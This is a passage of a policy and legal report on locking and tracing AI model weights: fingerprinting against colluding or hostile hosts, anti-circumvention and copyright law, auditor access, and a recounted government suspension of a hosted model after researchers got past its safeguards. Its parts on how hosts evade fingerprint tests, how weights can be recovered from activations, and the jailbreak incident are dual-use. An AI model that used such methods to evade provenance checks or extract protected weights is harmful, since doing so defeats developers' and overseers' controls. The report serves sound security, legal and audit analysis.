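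Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counter this by giving the copies overlapping sets of fingerprints. The developer adds each fingerprint to each copy with probability p. When it tests a suspicious service, it gives each customer one point for every detected fingerprint that is in that customer's copy. The customer with the most points is the suspect.

Colluders can't spot a fingerprint that all their copies contain, because the copies give the same response. One test had 2,048 marked copies and three colluding customers, and each copy had a probability p of 0.243 of containing any given fingerprint. With 2,048 fingerprints, each copy would contain about 500, and all three colluders would share about 2,048 × 0.243<sup>3</sup>, or 29. If the colluders refused to answer whenever their copies disagreed, only those 29 fingerprints would still work. Each colluder's copy would contain all 29, while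 an innocent customer's would contain about seven on average. With more than about 2,000 fingerprints, the method identified a colluder almost every time.

Larger groups are much harder to trace. The number of fingerprints that guarantees tracing a group of K colluders grows in proportion to 2<sup>K</sup>K<sup>K+1</sup>, so going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues expect groups to stay small because K colluders must run K models to answer each prompt. The method is also guaranteed to find one member of the group, but not all of them.

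Colluders can instead average their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one copy. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies this in federated learning, where several participants train a model together. It found that placing a different mark in each participant's copy was not enough to make tracing reliable. Tracing worked better when the training included simulated collusion.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes marks designed to prevent colluders from combining their copies into a working model. Tracing can begin only after the combined model has been made. The method is for image generators and may not carry over to language models.

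### Fingerprints against a hostile host

Fine-tuning on general instructions tests how fingerprints hold up when the host isn't trying to remove them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that is trying to remove them. This host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts.

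The attacks evaded every test for eight of the ten schemes, 94% of tests for another and 65% for the last. The models usually lost little of their usefulness. The eight include the method with room for 24,576 fingerprints. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on OML, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness.

Sending more tests does not help if a host evades all of them. For the scheme with a 65% evasion rate, the detection formula still gives an 83% chance that 100 tests will catch the host that cheats on 5% of prompts. The experiments used models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, so the results may differ for larger models.

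*EverTracer* (2025) describes a newer kind of fingerprint that is detected from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. A dishonest host can withhold those probabilities, and the fingerprint's designers had not tested it against attacks meant to remove it.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the service and can control what testers see. If someone instead posts the weights publicly, as happened with Miqu, the developer can download them and try the secret prompts on its own computer. To defeat this test, the leaker would have to damage the fingerprints in the weights before posting them.

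These methods don't detect private use, because a tester can send secret prompts only to a service that accepts prompts from strangers. A company that uses a model internally, a criminal with a leaked copy at home and a state laboratory offer no such service. In these cases, n in the detection formula is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero. In a presentation of their work, Cheng and colleagues list private use among the weaknesses of OML 1.0. A host that is caught and loses its deposit also still has a working copy of the model.

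### Lost sales and misuse

A developer that wants to protect its revenue needs most users to comply. If 2% of a model's users avoid paying, the developer loses roughly 2% of its sales. If a lock stops nine out of ten of those who avoid paying, the loss falls to roughly 0.2%, and the developer can reasonably call the lock a success.

Similarly, the total harm from misuse such as fraud or harassment depends partly on how many people commit it, so a lock that stops most of them can prevent most of the harm.

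One person who gets past the lock may be enough to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. In the example, the lock still leaves 20 people with copies outside the developer's control. If each independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 18%, compared with 87% for the original 200. The 18% figure is probably too optimistic. People who give up at the first obstacle are unlikely to be capable of building a weapon, so the remaining 20 would probably include the most dangerous of the 200.

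Penalties after the fact have a similar limit. A deposit can repay a developer for lost sales, but "harm cannot be monetized," as Cheng and colleagues put it. They consider OML 1.0 a way to make hosts pay, not a way to prevent dangerous answers. Preventing those would require a lock that works before the model responds.

Delay can still reduce the danger if someone uses the time. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a lock that holds for three months gives software makers three months to fix those flaws. Defenses against a new disease may take years to develop. Unlike the sales of a computer game, the danger would not necessarily fade after 12 weeks.

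## Anti-circumvention law and model weights

Many countries make it unlawful to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for breaking it, even without proof that anyone then copied the work. A developer could use such a law against a recipient who breaks the lock on its model. But the law applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects model weights. The law also covers only locks, so it does not apply to a user who ignores a license term requiring them to update a model or stop using it, though that may be a breach of contract.

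### Section 1201 and encrypted weights

Congress passed section 1201 of the US Copyright Act in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. The section bans circumventing a measure that controls access to a protected work. It also bans trafficking in tools that defeat either access controls or measures that protect the owner's other rights, such as copy controls. It does not ban the act of circumventing a copy control, so a developer is better off if the courts treat its lock as an access control.

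A measure "effectively controls access" if it ordinarily requires people to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work. A license server that checks an attestation before releasing a key fits this definition well.

Anti-circumvention law can protect a technical control even if it is weak. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The court rejected the argument that the DVD encryption was too weak to count as an effective control.

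A lock on one route to a work may not count as an access control if another route is open. Lexmark's printers ran their software only if a toner cartridge passed a check. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), an appeals court held that the check did not control access to the software, because anyone who bought a printer could read the software from its memory. Encrypted weights on a disk have no such open route. Key-dependent models are a harder case, because anyone can read the altered weights, and the key is needed only to get good answers from them. A customer who copies decrypted weights out of ordinary memory could also cite *Lexmark*, though the developer could reply that the weights reached the memory only because its server had released the key.

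Circumventing a measure means decrypting an encrypted work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. Extracting the model key and decrypting the file is clearly circumvention. Forging an attestation to obtain the key, or turning back a clock to extend a lease, probably counts as bypassing the measure. Distilling a model through its normal interface is not circumvention, because it does not bypass or disable any measure.

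American courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers tried to stop a rival from selling compatible remote controls. The appeals court required a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right that copyright protects. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the appeals court for the western states held that circumventing an access control can be unlawful without such a connection.

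The second view suits developers, many of which are in California, because they would not have to prove that a customer infringed copyright after unlocking a model. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* defends a broad ban, arguing that breaking an access control can cause the same harm as infringement and lead to more infringement. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes critics' concern that manufacturers of durable goods were using the law to keep out competitors.

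### Tools and penalties

The trafficking ban covers a tool if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention. Giving the tool away is no defense. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting or linking to DeCSS, even though the court accepted that computer code is speech.

A program that unlocks one company's sealed models would be an obvious target for Section 1201. The published designs for the DDRop interposer are a less obvious target because the device attacks protected memory in general and researchers use it to study processors. The section also states that makers of computing products need not design them to respond to any particular lock, so a developer cannot use it to force chipmakers to block unlicensed weights.

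Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device. A customer who unlocked a model once would owe at most $2,500 in statutory damages, a tiny fraction of what a leading model is worth. Someone who sold 1,000 copies of an unlocking tool would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million if the court counted each copy separately. The court can also issue an injunction and order the destruction of devices used in the violation.

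Criminal penalties are much heavier, with a fine of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison for a first offense, but they apply only to someone who acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A person who unlocks a model and posts it for free, out of conviction or for fun, might not meet that condition.

### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

If copyright does not protect model weights, section 1201 does not protect a lock that guards only weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that United States copyright probably does not protect weights.

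Henderson and Lemley's main argument is about authorship. A developer chooses the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual weights. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without human creative control. It compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training just as well.

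A developer could answer that a photographer owns a photograph without choosing each pixel. The developer decides in some detail how the model should behave and trains it repeatedly until it does. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have considerable control over a model's behavior but do not think this amounts to writing the weights.

The courts have not settled how much human control a work needs to qualify for copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused copyright for a work because it had no human author (Penn Libraries). Thaler had named his machine as the author, so the case did not test work that a human had guided closely. *Allen v. Perlmutter* may test this, because it concerns an image that Jason Allen made with the help of AI. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that both sides had asked the court for judgment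 and that the case was still pending in late November 2026. A win for Allen would give developers a better argument for copyright in model weights, though an image is a more familiar kind of creative work than a file of numbers.

The next objection is that weights are functional. US copyright does not cover a procedure, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect instructions for turning inputs into outputs. Copyright does protect software, which is also functional, even in its machine-readable form. But a compiler produces that form from code that a programmer wrote, and weights have no equivalent human-written source.

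A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and treat the weights as a form of that collection. The selection would have to be creative, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering whatever is available on the internet and filtering it automatically is creative enough. Even if it were, the weights would have to be substantially similar to the collection, and they rarely are.

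The developer's most promising route may be to encrypt the weights together with the software that runs the model, which Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably covers. Anyone who broke the encryption would then also gain access to a protected program, which might satisfy a court that followed *MDY*. A court that followed *Chamberlain* could ask whether the customer had done anything with the program that copyright forbids. If the same program were freely available elsewhere, *Lexmark* would also help the customer.

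A developer could also train a model to memorize text the developer owns and argue that the lock protects that text. Henderson and Lemley call the idea that a model is a way of storing such text technically dubious. They also expect developers to avoid the argument, because copyright owners make a similar one when they sue AI companies over training.

### The European version of the question

The test in European copyright law is whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, objects, much as the American authors do, that weights are numbers rather than text in a programming language and that no programmer controls how they come out. He notes the counterargument that compiled software is also numerical and unreadable. The small program that runs the model is ordinary software and raises no special difficulty.

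The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and depends on investment rather than creativity. It covers an orderly collection of independent items that people can access individually, if the maker invested heavily in obtaining, checking or presenting them. It is hard to call model weights independent, because one weight means little apart from the others, although training a leading model takes heavy investment and software can look up any weight by its position. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, does not count toward the right. This suggests that training costs would not count, because training creates the weights. American developers face another obstacle, because the right generally belongs only to makers based in the EU.

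Britain has an unusual rule that could help developers claim copyright in model weights. If a computer generates a literary or artistic work without a human author, the copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. A developer would still have to show that weights are an original literary or artistic work, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

### Rulings that answer a different question

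Two European courts ruled on model weights in November 2025, but neither decided whether a developer owns copyright in them. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of its training photographs because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized.

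According to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026), the US Copyright Office's 2025 pre-publication report treats a model's ability to memorize and reproduce works as a possible source of infringement.

These rulings and reports concern the rights of people whose work was used to train models. If a court found that a locked model contained copies of songs, the lock would control access to protected works, but those works would belong to the songwriters. The developer would also have to admit copying the songs to make its case.

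No court or copyright office appears to have ruled directly on a developer's copyright in weights. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms of responsible use. The closest thing to a test came in 2023, when Meta's first Llama model leaked and Meta sent copyright notices asking sites such as GitHub to remove copies. Meta gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

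### Article 6 and the rule for computer programs

Article 6 of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive requires member states to prohibit the circumvention of effective technological measures and the trade in tools for it. It names encryption as an example of such a measure. The ban on circumvention covers only people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing a measure, which a customer who forged an attestation would find hard to deny.

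The measure must restrict acts that the rightholder has not authorized. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the law protects a measure only to the extent that it prevents acts that need the rightholder's permission, and that the protection must be proportionate. This reading is closer to *Chamberlain* than to *MDY*. If weights are a protected work, a developer could probably meet the condition, because loading a model copies the weights into memory, which needs permission.

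Computer programs have a separate, weaker rule. Article 7 of the Software Directive requires remedies against people who circulate, or possess for commercial purposes, tools whose sole intended purpose is to remove or circumvent a program's protection. It does not require a ban on the act of circumvention.

| | US, section 1201(a) | EU, InfoSoc Directive | EU, Software Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
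| What the lock must guard | A copyrighted work | A copyrighted work, a protected database or similar material | A computer program |
| Breaking the lock | Unlawful | Unlawful if the person knows or should know | Outside this rule |
| Supplying tools | Unlawful if circumvention is the main purpose | Similar to the US rule | Unlawful if circumvention is the sole purpose |
| Connection with infringement | Courts disagree | The lock must restrict acts that need permission | The circumvention must be unauthorized |

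Arguing that weights are a computer program may help an EU developer establish copyright, but the lock would then fall under the Software Directive's weaker anti-circumvention rule. A tool with any genuine purpose besides circumvention might then escape liability. The directive also lets lawful users study how a program works and, under strict conditions, decompile it to make other programs compatible with it.

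### Exemptions for interoperability and research

Section 1201 contains several permanent exemptions, but each fits locked weights poorly.

The interoperability exemption lets the lawful user of a computer program get past a lock to identify the parts needed to make an independently written program work with it. A customer who wanted to run a sealed model in different inference software might try to rely on this exemption, but would have to argue that weights are a program. The exemption also covers only what is necessary for compatibility and does not allow the customer to publish the model.

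The encryption-research exemption allows someone to break a lock to study flaws in the encryption. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and must first have made a good-faith effort to get permission, though the exemption can still apply if permission is refused. The encrypted work must also be published, and a model delivered only to ten hospitals might not count. Because the exemption covers only encryption research, it would not protect someone who unlocked a model to find out whether it gives dangerous answers.

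The security testing exemption requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer, not the owner of the work, so a hospital could authorize a test of its own server. But the exemption covers accessing a computer solely to find or correct a security flaw, and a court might not extend it to extracting the weights.

The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's recommendation. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, and Blaze and Bellovin asked for its renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. These temporary exemptions excuse only the act of circumvention and are no defense to a charge of trafficking, so a researcher may be allowed to break a lock even though nobody is allowed to supply the tool for doing so.

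### The 2024 decision on AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI systems to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The proposal later expanded to cover research on other harmful outputs. Henderson and Lemley note that the Justice Department supported an exemption. Opponents said the petitioners had not shown that the research would be non-infringing.

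Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) says the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full.

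The refusal came with a clarification. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that, in the Office's view, common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. Henderson and Lemley read the recommendation as covering attempts to get past a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning. The security company HackerOne had asked for the clarification. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the clarification lowered the legal risk for independent researchers.

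This does little to help research on locked weights. Prompting a hosted chatbot to break its rules doesn't involve decrypting anything, but inspecting a sealed model's weights without the developer's help does, and the law lists decryption as an example of circumvention. The reason for refusing the exemption doesn't apply either, because the obstacle to studying a sealed model on the researcher's own server is the lock and the law against circumventing it.

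The next round of exemptions is a chance to raise the point. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced on October 28, 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. That would keep the security-research exemption in force until October 2030. The Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. It set deadlines of December 7, 2026 for supporters' evidence, February 2027 for opposing comments, and March 2027 for replies. The petition period for new exemptions closed in August 2026, so a researcher whose request falls outside the ten classes will probably have to wait until the following round.

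### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law avoids the authorship problem because it doesn't require an author. US federal law and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive both protect information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers should qualify. If the developer delivers a copy, encryption, sealed hardware and confidentiality agreements would help show that it was still taking reasonable steps.

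Trade secret law forbids stealing a secret or disclosing it in breach of a duty. It generally allows people to reverse engineer a lawfully obtained product unless they have validly agreed not to. Legal protection for locked weights therefore depends on the contract as much as on the lock. A hospital that promised to keep the weights confidential would be liable for extracting and sharing them, but someone who bought a phone with a locked model inside might have made no enforceable promise.

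If a hospital employee leaks the weights, the developer can sue the employee and anyone else who used the weights knowing, or having reason to know, that they came from a breach. A court may still treat the weights as secret if the developer has them removed before more than a few people see them. Once copies are widely available, the weights are no longer secret. The developer can still claim damages from the leaker, but it has little legal recourse against strangers who download the model later.

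### Whom the law can reach

The law works best against businesses. A company that sells an unlocking tool or builds a public service on an unlocked model is easy to find and sue, and it has money to lose. Its customers and investors may also avoid it if they expect a lawsuit.

Websites that host code are another practical target. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub received more claims about circumvention in 2025 than in any earlier year on record, partly because of a few very large takedowns. However, developers cannot easily make such sites search for leaked models, because the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026) that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement unless it intended to contribute to it.

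An anonymous leaker is much harder to hold liable, and a lawsuit cannot recall the leaked copies. Leakers and users may also live in countries where enforcement is slow or the rules differ. The WIPO Copyright Treaty obliges its members to provide remedies against circumvention, but leaves the details to national law and does not specify whether weights are a protected work. States are even harder to hold liable. Section 1201 exempts authorized law-enforcement and intelligence work by American authorities, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to comply with an American court.

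Anti-circumvention law also doesn't cover someone who downloads and runs a plaintext copy, because the copy has no lock to circumvent. To stop that person, the developer needs copyright in the weights or a trade secret that has survived the leak. A license won't help if the person never agreed to it, because a contract binds only the people who made it. Uncertainty about whether copyright covers weights therefore matters most after a leak, when the developer has already lost technical control.

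Safety researchers are easier to find than leakers because they publish under their own names and often work for universities with cautious lawyers. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that companies have often used the DMCA to retaliate against security researchers and that this has discouraged research. Researchers who attack trusted hardware can limit their legal risk by putting their own test data inside it, as the Skyfall researchers did. Someone who wants to check a particular sealed model for hidden dangers can't substitute test data for the model.

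These researchers can take little comfort from the uncertainty about copyright, because they might win only after years in court. A developer could remove much of the risk by promising in writing not to sue over good-faith research and by giving vetted researchers the key.

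## Which benefits of open release survive locking

Someone who downloads ordinary open weights can study the model, change it and keep using it without asking the developer. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open release into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. A lock affects some of these benefits much more than others.

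The table compares three ways to supply a model that the developer does not want to publish outright. It assumes that customers keep to the agreement and do not tamper with the lock. A license-server copy runs in ordinary memory, so the customer can use any software the license allows.

| Benefit of open weights | License-server copy | Sealed model on the customer's hardware | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
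| Private local use | Yes | Yes, if the approved program sends nothing out | No, the host receives the prompts |
| Offline use | Until the lease expires | Until the lease expires or a restart requires the key again | No |
| Cost control | Partial, because the developer sets the license fee | Partial, and the customer needs particular hardware | Little, because the host sets the price |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if the license allows it | Only with the approved program | Only with the host's tools |
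| Study of internals | Yes, if the license allows it | Only with approved tools | Only what the host reveals |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the license allows it | Answers freely, internals with approval | Answers under the host's rules, internals by invitation |
| Reproducible research | While the key is available | While the key, hardware and approved software are available | Until the host changes or retires the model |
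| Redistribution | Encrypted file only | Encrypted file only | No |
| Assurance against withdrawal | No | No | No |

Both kinds of local copy can keep prompts away from the developer, which may matter most to a hospital. They do less to control costs. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights let organizations match the model to the job and save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. Any company may host an openly licensed model, so hosts compete on price. A locked model has a single licensor, which could raise its fee after the customer has bought the servers.

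Losing redistribution matters most to people the developer has little commercial reason to serve. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights make it easier to adapt a model to neglected languages and specialist tasks. Toh and Jain note that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of relatively few originals. A clinic could pass on the encrypted file of a locked model, but the next clinic would need its own license.

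### Fine-tuning inside a sealed environment

Customers can already fine-tune some models without receiving the weights. On Tinker, a service run by the AI company Thinking Machines, customers train a hosted model with their own data and methods. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* claims that this captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. However, customers have to send their training data to the provider, which some hospitals could not do with patient records.

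A sealed model could offer similar training on the hospital's own server. The program could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights W unchanged. In a common method, each adapted layer uses:

W′ = W + BA

If W has n rows and n columns, B has r columns and A has r rows, so the adapter contains 2nr numbers instead of n<sup>2</sup>. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million weights. The process might work like this:

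1. The hospital sends its training records into the confidential virtual machine that holds the model.
2. The approved program trains A and B.
3. The program tests the adapted model's safeguards.
4. If the model passes, the program encrypts the adapter and saves it on the hospital's disk for later use.

The safety test is necessary because even ordinary training data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as Tse and colleagues report. The developer cannot inspect the hospital's training records without invading patients' privacy, so the test must run inside the sealed program. A dishonest customer might still train the adapter to behave well only during the test.

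The developer must also decide whether the adapter may leave the sealed environment. The adapter is too small to contain all the original weights, but its values depend on them, so a customer who trained thousands of adapters on carefully chosen data might learn something about the model. The hospital would not want the developer to have a copy, because an adapter can memorize patient records. The developer and the hospital could encrypt the adapter under two keys, one held by each, so that neither could use it alone.

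Who owns the adapter depends mainly on the contract. The hospital supplied the records and the developer supplied the model, but it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, including the adapter. Even if the hospital owns the adapter under the contract, the adapter is of little use without the model it was trained for. If the developer revokes that model, the hospital has to train a new adapter for another one, so it should keep its training data and a record of its methods outside the sealed environment.

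### Why auditors need more than answers

An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. Most third-party evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A sealed copy, unlike a hosted service, lets an auditor run these tests without showing the developer the questions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

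Their main argument is that black-box tests can find failures but cannot show that a model has none, because nobody can try every prompt. They describe several methods that require more access:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Answers |
| Attacks guided by the model's likely next tokens | Token probabilities |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Gradients, which are calculated from the weights |
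| Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally | Weights or activations |
| Searches for hidden abilities | Permission to fine-tune |

A gradient shows how a small change in each input would affect a chosen result. An auditor can use it to calculate which changes bring a failure closer, instead of guessing. This is harder with language models, but gradients still help narrow the search. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models, so open weights have also helped researchers test closed ones.

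Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' political views. Black-box tests could produce many even-handed answers without ruling out bias in the next one. An auditor with access to the activations could train a simple classifier on them to detect whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier could detect this, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats the two groups alike. Such methods are imperfect, and one classifier's failure would not prove that the information was absent.

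Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden. Testing a locked model this way shows what someone might be able to do with the weights after breaking the lock.

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which would let an auditor run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. A sealed model could provide this through a research mode in the approved program. The difficulty is that the results of an analysis can reveal the weights. Suppose an auditor records n independent inputs to a layer as the columns of X, and the layer's outputs, before the activation function, as the columns of Y. If the layer simply multiplies its inputs by W, then:

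Y = WX, so W = YX<sup>−1</sup>

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the auditor could in principle recover W from the activations for 4,096 suitable tokens, about as many as in eight 500-token answers. To prevent this, the program could release only a summary, such as the classifier's accuracy. That may be enough for an auditor with a specific question, but it restricts researchers who need to explore the activations before they know what to look for.

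Somebody also has to approve each new analysis program, because each one changes the software's measurement. If the developer alone decides, it could block a test that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues suggest having someone adjudicate the developer's objections. They also describe a system in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include secure enclaves among the tools that could give auditors deeper access without exposing sensitive information. But they note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large models.

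Some research could be done on a substitute for the locked model. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, and argues that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Researchers could use an analog to develop general methods, but not to determine whether a particular sealed model contains a hidden backdoor. A license-server copy would be easier to study than a sealed one, but the license would have to permit the research, because the legal exemptions for research are narrow.

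### Running the same model in ten years

Researchers need the same model the original team used to repeat an experiment. Charnock and colleagues stress continued access to a model after newer versions replace it. A sealed copy also has an advantage over a hosted one here, because its hashes and attestation can show that neither the weights nor the software has changed.

Besides the file, a researcher who wanted to run a 2026 sealed model in 2036 would need a working processor of the right type, the chipmaker's certificates and a server that still releases the key. Suppose each of these three independently has a 95% chance of surviving any given year. The chance that all three last ten years is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. With open weights, the researcher needs only one surviving copy of the file and some way to run it.

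Security updates create another problem. By 2036, people will probably have found flaws in the software that the developer approved in 2026. If the license server still accepts that software, a customer could exploit them to extract the weights. If the server requires an update, the researcher no longer has exactly the same system, and the results may differ slightly.

The developer could deposit the key with a national library, with instructions to publish it after ten years. This would restore most of the benefits in the table for an old model that was no longer worth selling, provided it was not dangerous. Even open weights don't let researchers repeat the training, because that also requires the original data and code, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

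### What counts as open

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Developers must also supply the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

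A revocable model fails this test because its users need the developer's continuing permission. A sealed model also restricts study and modification. Critics are therefore right to object if a developer calls such a model open source. Most downloadable models fail the test too, because their developers withhold the training code or data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But unlike users of a revocable model, people who download an ordinary open-weight model can at least keep it.

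Supporters of sealed models compare them with hosted services rather than with open release. A hospital or government that can't send its data to an outside server may have no other way to use a leading company's best model. Sealing gives these customers access they would otherwise lack if the developer would never have published the weights. But if the developer would have published them, sealing takes benefits away from everyone who could have downloaded the model.

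Critics can reasonably worry that better locks would lead developers who now publish their models to lock them instead. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism". Sealed models would reduce that risk only for customers who could pass the developer's checks and afford the hardware.

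### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

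Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order.

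The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same and that the government did not explain its national security concern in detail in the order. It objected that a narrow weakness did not justify "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in getting the model back online.

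The episode also shows why a government might want such a switch. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned, the filter applied to every user, though Anthropic admits it also blocks harmless requests more often.

Fable 5 was a hosted service, so Anthropic could withdraw it immediately. A sealed copy with a 24-hour lease would have stopped by the following evening if Anthropic had refused to renew it. With a 31-day lease and daily renewals, a copy could have kept running until about July 12, after the government had lifted the order. A hospital with the longer lease would have avoided the interruption, but so would anyone the government had good reason to cut off.

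Sealing would not have solved the nationality problem either. Anthropic might have known which hospital held a copy, but not the nationality of every employee who used it. To be sure of complying, it might have had to cut off any customer with foreign staff.

### Who controls the switch

In *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, a blog post about the suspension, Granier accepts that powerful models can be dangerous, but he worries more about who can turn them off and what would stop that power from being used against lawful users. A government can order a company to close a service, but it can't reach copies of open weights on people's own computers in the same way. Granier argues that the ability to leave a provider restrains those in power.

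A company could also misuse its power to recall a model by refusing to renew a competitor's lease or demanding a higher price from a hospital that relies on the model. A government could cut off another country during a trade dispute. Even without misuse, customers would lose their models if the license server shut down permanently.

Contracts could limit these risks by listing the permitted reasons for revocation and requiring notice and a right of appeal. An independent key holder could refuse an improper request from the developer, though a government could still give it orders. A customer might prefer a key holder in its own country, but that would make it harder for the developer's government to enforce a justified recall. Notice periods and appeals would also delay the shutdown of a dangerous model.

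Anthropic does not oppose government recalls in principle, and says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would do more to prevent abuse than changing the lock, because a cryptographic signature works the same way whether or not the recall order is fair.

Granier would regulate the hospitals, lenders and DNA-synthesis companies that use AI or supply dangerous materials, rather than the publishers of weights. This could work where the harm has to involve a regulated business. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, which a person can launch from home with a downloaded model.

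### Where locked weights fit in tiered release

Several recent proposals set out stages or tiers of access in place of a choice between publishing weights and withholding them. They differ on who should decide how much access to allow.

| Proposal | How it divides access | Where locked weights could fit |
|---|---|---|
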